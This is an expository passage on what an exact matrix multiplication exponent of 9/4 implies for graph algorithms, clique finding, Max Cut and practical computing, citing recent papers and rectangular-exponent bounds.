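If ω were 2, then ω(r) would be 2 for every r up to 1, and the second method's exponent would be 3 − r. The two methods would still take the same time at r = 1/2, and the running time would still be n^2.5. Exponent 2 would have sped up only the computation of the shorter paths, which doesn't determine the total running time. Zwick's original bound was n^2.575, and better rectangular algorithms had lowered it to n^2.5302 by 2012.

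### Which algorithms lose by it

An algorithm runs as fast as it would if ω were 2 when its slowest step uses thin products with k ≤ 1/2, but it is slower if that step needs thicker ones. Uznański substitutes his bound into the running-time formulas of several known algorithms. The figures for ω = 2 in the table below come from the same formulas.

| Task | If ω were 2 | With the true exponents |
|---|---|---|
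| Triangle in a graph with m edges | m^1.333 | m^1.385 |
| Zwick's shortest paths | n^2.5 | n^2.5 |
| Least k with aᵢₖ = bₖⱼ = 1, for all i and j | n^2.5 | n^2.5 |
| A lowest common ancestor for every pair in a directed graph without cycles | n^2.333 | n^2.366 |
| Number of differing positions for every pair among n strings of length n | n^2.5 | n^2.589 |
| Updating a matrix inverse after one entry changes | n^1.25 | n^1.310 |

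For the strings, the exponent ρ solves the equation ρ = ω(4 − ρ). At the solution, the inner dimension is about n^1.41, and the true matrix multiplication exponent is 0.18 above the minimum. This raises the exponent of the running time by half as much, 0.09.

The value of ω also affects sparse matrix multiplication. An algorithm by Yuster and Zwick multiplies two n×n matrices with at most m nonzero entries each in about n² steps if m is at most n^1.25. If ω were 2, m could be as large as n^1.5.

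Newer algorithms rely on the rectangular bounds. *Faster Deterministic All-Pairs Shortest Paths with Real Edge Weights* (2026) uses ω(1/2) = 2. Because it counts operations on single bits, it first needs matrix multiplication schemes with rational rather than complex coefficients. *A Matrix Lee-Sidford Barrier and Faster Semidefinite Programming* (2026) takes the numbers in its running times from Uznański's theorem. Semidefinite programming is a kind of optimisation in which the unknown is a matrix.

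Since the rectangular exponents are exact, no better algebraic scheme for matrix products can lower the figures in the right-hand column. Other methods might still lower the figures for graph problems, because their matrices contain only zeros and ones, and the exponent for Boolean circuits is still unknown.

### A running time is not a lower bound

The theorem determines the running time of an algorithm that calls matrix multiplication as a subroutine. It doesn't show that the problem is that hard, since another algorithm might solve it faster without multiplying matrices. Transferring the lower bound requires a reduction from matrix multiplication to the problem.

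Such a reduction exists for an algebraic version of the triangle problem. For three n×n matrices of variables A, B and C, the trace of ABC is a sum with one term for each possible triangle. Its partial derivatives with respect to the entries of C are the entries of AB. Walter Baur and Strassen proved in 1983 that a circuit for a polynomial can be turned into a circuit for all its partial derivatives that is larger by only a constant factor. An arithmetic circuit for the trace therefore needs on the order of n^(9/4) operations.

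The known reduction from Boolean matrix multiplication to triangle detection is too weak to rule out an n²-step algorithm for deciding whether a graph contains a triangle. Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Ryan Williams showed that if triangle detection takes T(n) steps, one can multiply Boolean matrices in about n² · T(n^(1/3)) steps. If T(n) were n², the least possible for a graph given as a matrix, multiplication would take about n^(8/3) steps. Known algorithms already multiply Boolean matrices faster than that, so triangle detection in n² steps would not contradict anything known about ω.

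Uznański has already reduced the n^2.5 running time for shortest paths to n^2.4999 by combining his rectangular bound with an algorithm from Alman and Vassilevska Williams's *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026). That algorithm computes the minimum-and-addition product slightly faster than the two methods above. The new running time is below what Zwick's algorithm would achieve if ω were 2.

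### Cliques

Clique finding shows most clearly that an algorithm whose running time depends on ω need not be the fastest. A k-clique is a set of k vertices, all joined to each other. In 1985 Jaroslav Nešetřil and Svatopluk Poljak reduced finding k-cliques, with k divisible by 3, to finding triangles. They build a new graph with a vertex for every clique of size k/3 in the original graph, and join two vertices if their cliques together form a clique of size 2k/3. A triangle in the new graph then corresponds to a k-clique in the original. If the original graph has n vertices, the new one has at most n^(k/3), so the method takes n^(ωk/3) steps, which is n^(3k/4) now that ω is known to be 9/4.

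Many researchers thought an exponent of about ωk/3 was optimal for finding k-cliques. The k-clique conjecture, as stated in *Finding Small Satisfying Assignments Faster Than Brute Force* (2020), is that no algorithm achieves an exponent of (ω/3 − ε)k plus a constant, for any fixed ε > 0. If it were true, ω would determine how hard it is to find large cliques.

Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Or Zamir refuted the k-Clique hypothesis on 6 November 2026, in *The k-Clique hypothesis is dead, for good*. Jabal Ameli, Mohrin and Nederlof (2026) report in *Counting 6-Cliques in O(n^{5.97}) time and O(log n) space* that the new algorithm counts k-cliques in n^((ω/3−c)k) steps for every sufficiently large k, where c is a positive constant that depends on neither k nor ω. The refutation therefore didn't depend on knowing the value of ω, which OpenAI settled 18 days later. With ω = 9/4, the algorithm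 takes n^((3/4−c)k) steps, which is fewer than n^(3k/4) by a factor that grows with k. It still multiplies matrices, but it also recursively reduces the problem to finding patterns with fewer edges.

Jabal Ameli and colleagues use a related idea to count 6-cliques with very little memory. Trying all sets of six vertices takes n⁶ steps. The method of Nešetřil and Poljak takes n^4.5 steps but has to store large tables. Their algorithm takes n^5.97 steps and uses O(log n) memory.

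It starts by making copies a′, b′, c′ and d′ of four of the six vertices and dividing the 15 edge tests between originals and copies. It then has to check that each copy equals its original. Vertex names are written in an alphabet of q letters, so at each position a pair of letters (x, y) has to equal a pair (x′, y′). To separate originals from copies, it writes this test as a sum of products, each multiplying a function of (x, y) by a function of (x′, y′). The direct expression has q² products.

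Jabal Ameli and colleagues first subtract the test for the swapped pair, whether (x, y) equals (y′, x′). The difference changes sign when x and y are exchanged, so it needs only q(q − 1)/2 products, less than half as many as the original test. The original test is the swapped test plus this difference. Multiplying out over all positions gives one term for each set of positions to swap. In a term with few swaps, the halving applies to most of the positions. A term with many swaps forces letters of a and b to agree with letters of c′ and d′, which leaves fewer combinations to try. Using the faster method for each term brings the total down to about n^(6−1/32).

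The algorithm also applies to Max Cut, the problem of dividing the vertices of a graph into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. Ryan Williams split the n vertices into three parts and reduced the problem to finding triangles in a graph with about 2^(n/3) vertices, which takes 2^(ωn/3) steps, or 1.682ⁿ for ω = 9/4. Jabal Ameli and colleagues use six parts instead and solve Max Cut in 1.994ⁿ steps with only polynomial memory.

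Tensor rank does not show the saving that circuits achieve for the k-clique problem. Zhou notes that for large k the problem's tensor has rank n^k, which is no better than trying every set of k vertices, while circuits, which can reuse intermediate results, need asymptotically fewer than n^(3k/4) operations.

### Why practical computing doesn't change

The exponent describes how the number of arithmetic operations grows as n tends to infinity. An algorithm with a near-optimal exponent applies a fixed identity for large matrices recursively to blocks, so the exponent describes its running time only for matrices much larger than those in the identity.

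Alman and Yu (2024), in *Improving the Leading Constant of Matrix Multiplication*, point out that this recursion also produces large constant factors. If the identity multiplies b×b matrices with t products, the standard analysis gives a running time of order b² · M^(log t / log b) for M×M matrices. In Pass's construction, b is more than 10^100, so the factor b² is more than 10^200.

Even without such constants, the gain would be modest. For matrices with a million rows, the ratio between n^2.371177 and n^2.25 is about 5. An exponent of 2 would have gained a further factor of 32, but the algorithms from a proof of ω = 2 could have been just as impractical. In practice, programs use the textbook method or a few rounds of Strassen's, and their speed depends heavily on how they move data through memory and divide the work among processors.

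The lower bound doesn't restrict these programs either. For 3×3 matrices it requires 12 multiplications, but Bläser had already proved that at least 19 are necessary, and the best known scheme, which Julian Laderman found in 1976, uses 23. For 4×4 matrices the theorem requires 23, while Strassen's method uses 49 and a scheme that AlphaEvolve found in 2025 uses 48. Better schemes may still exist for both sizes.

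The theorem also concerns exact products of arbitrary matrices. Programs can still save work when the matrices have many zeros or other special structure, or when an approximate answer is good enough.
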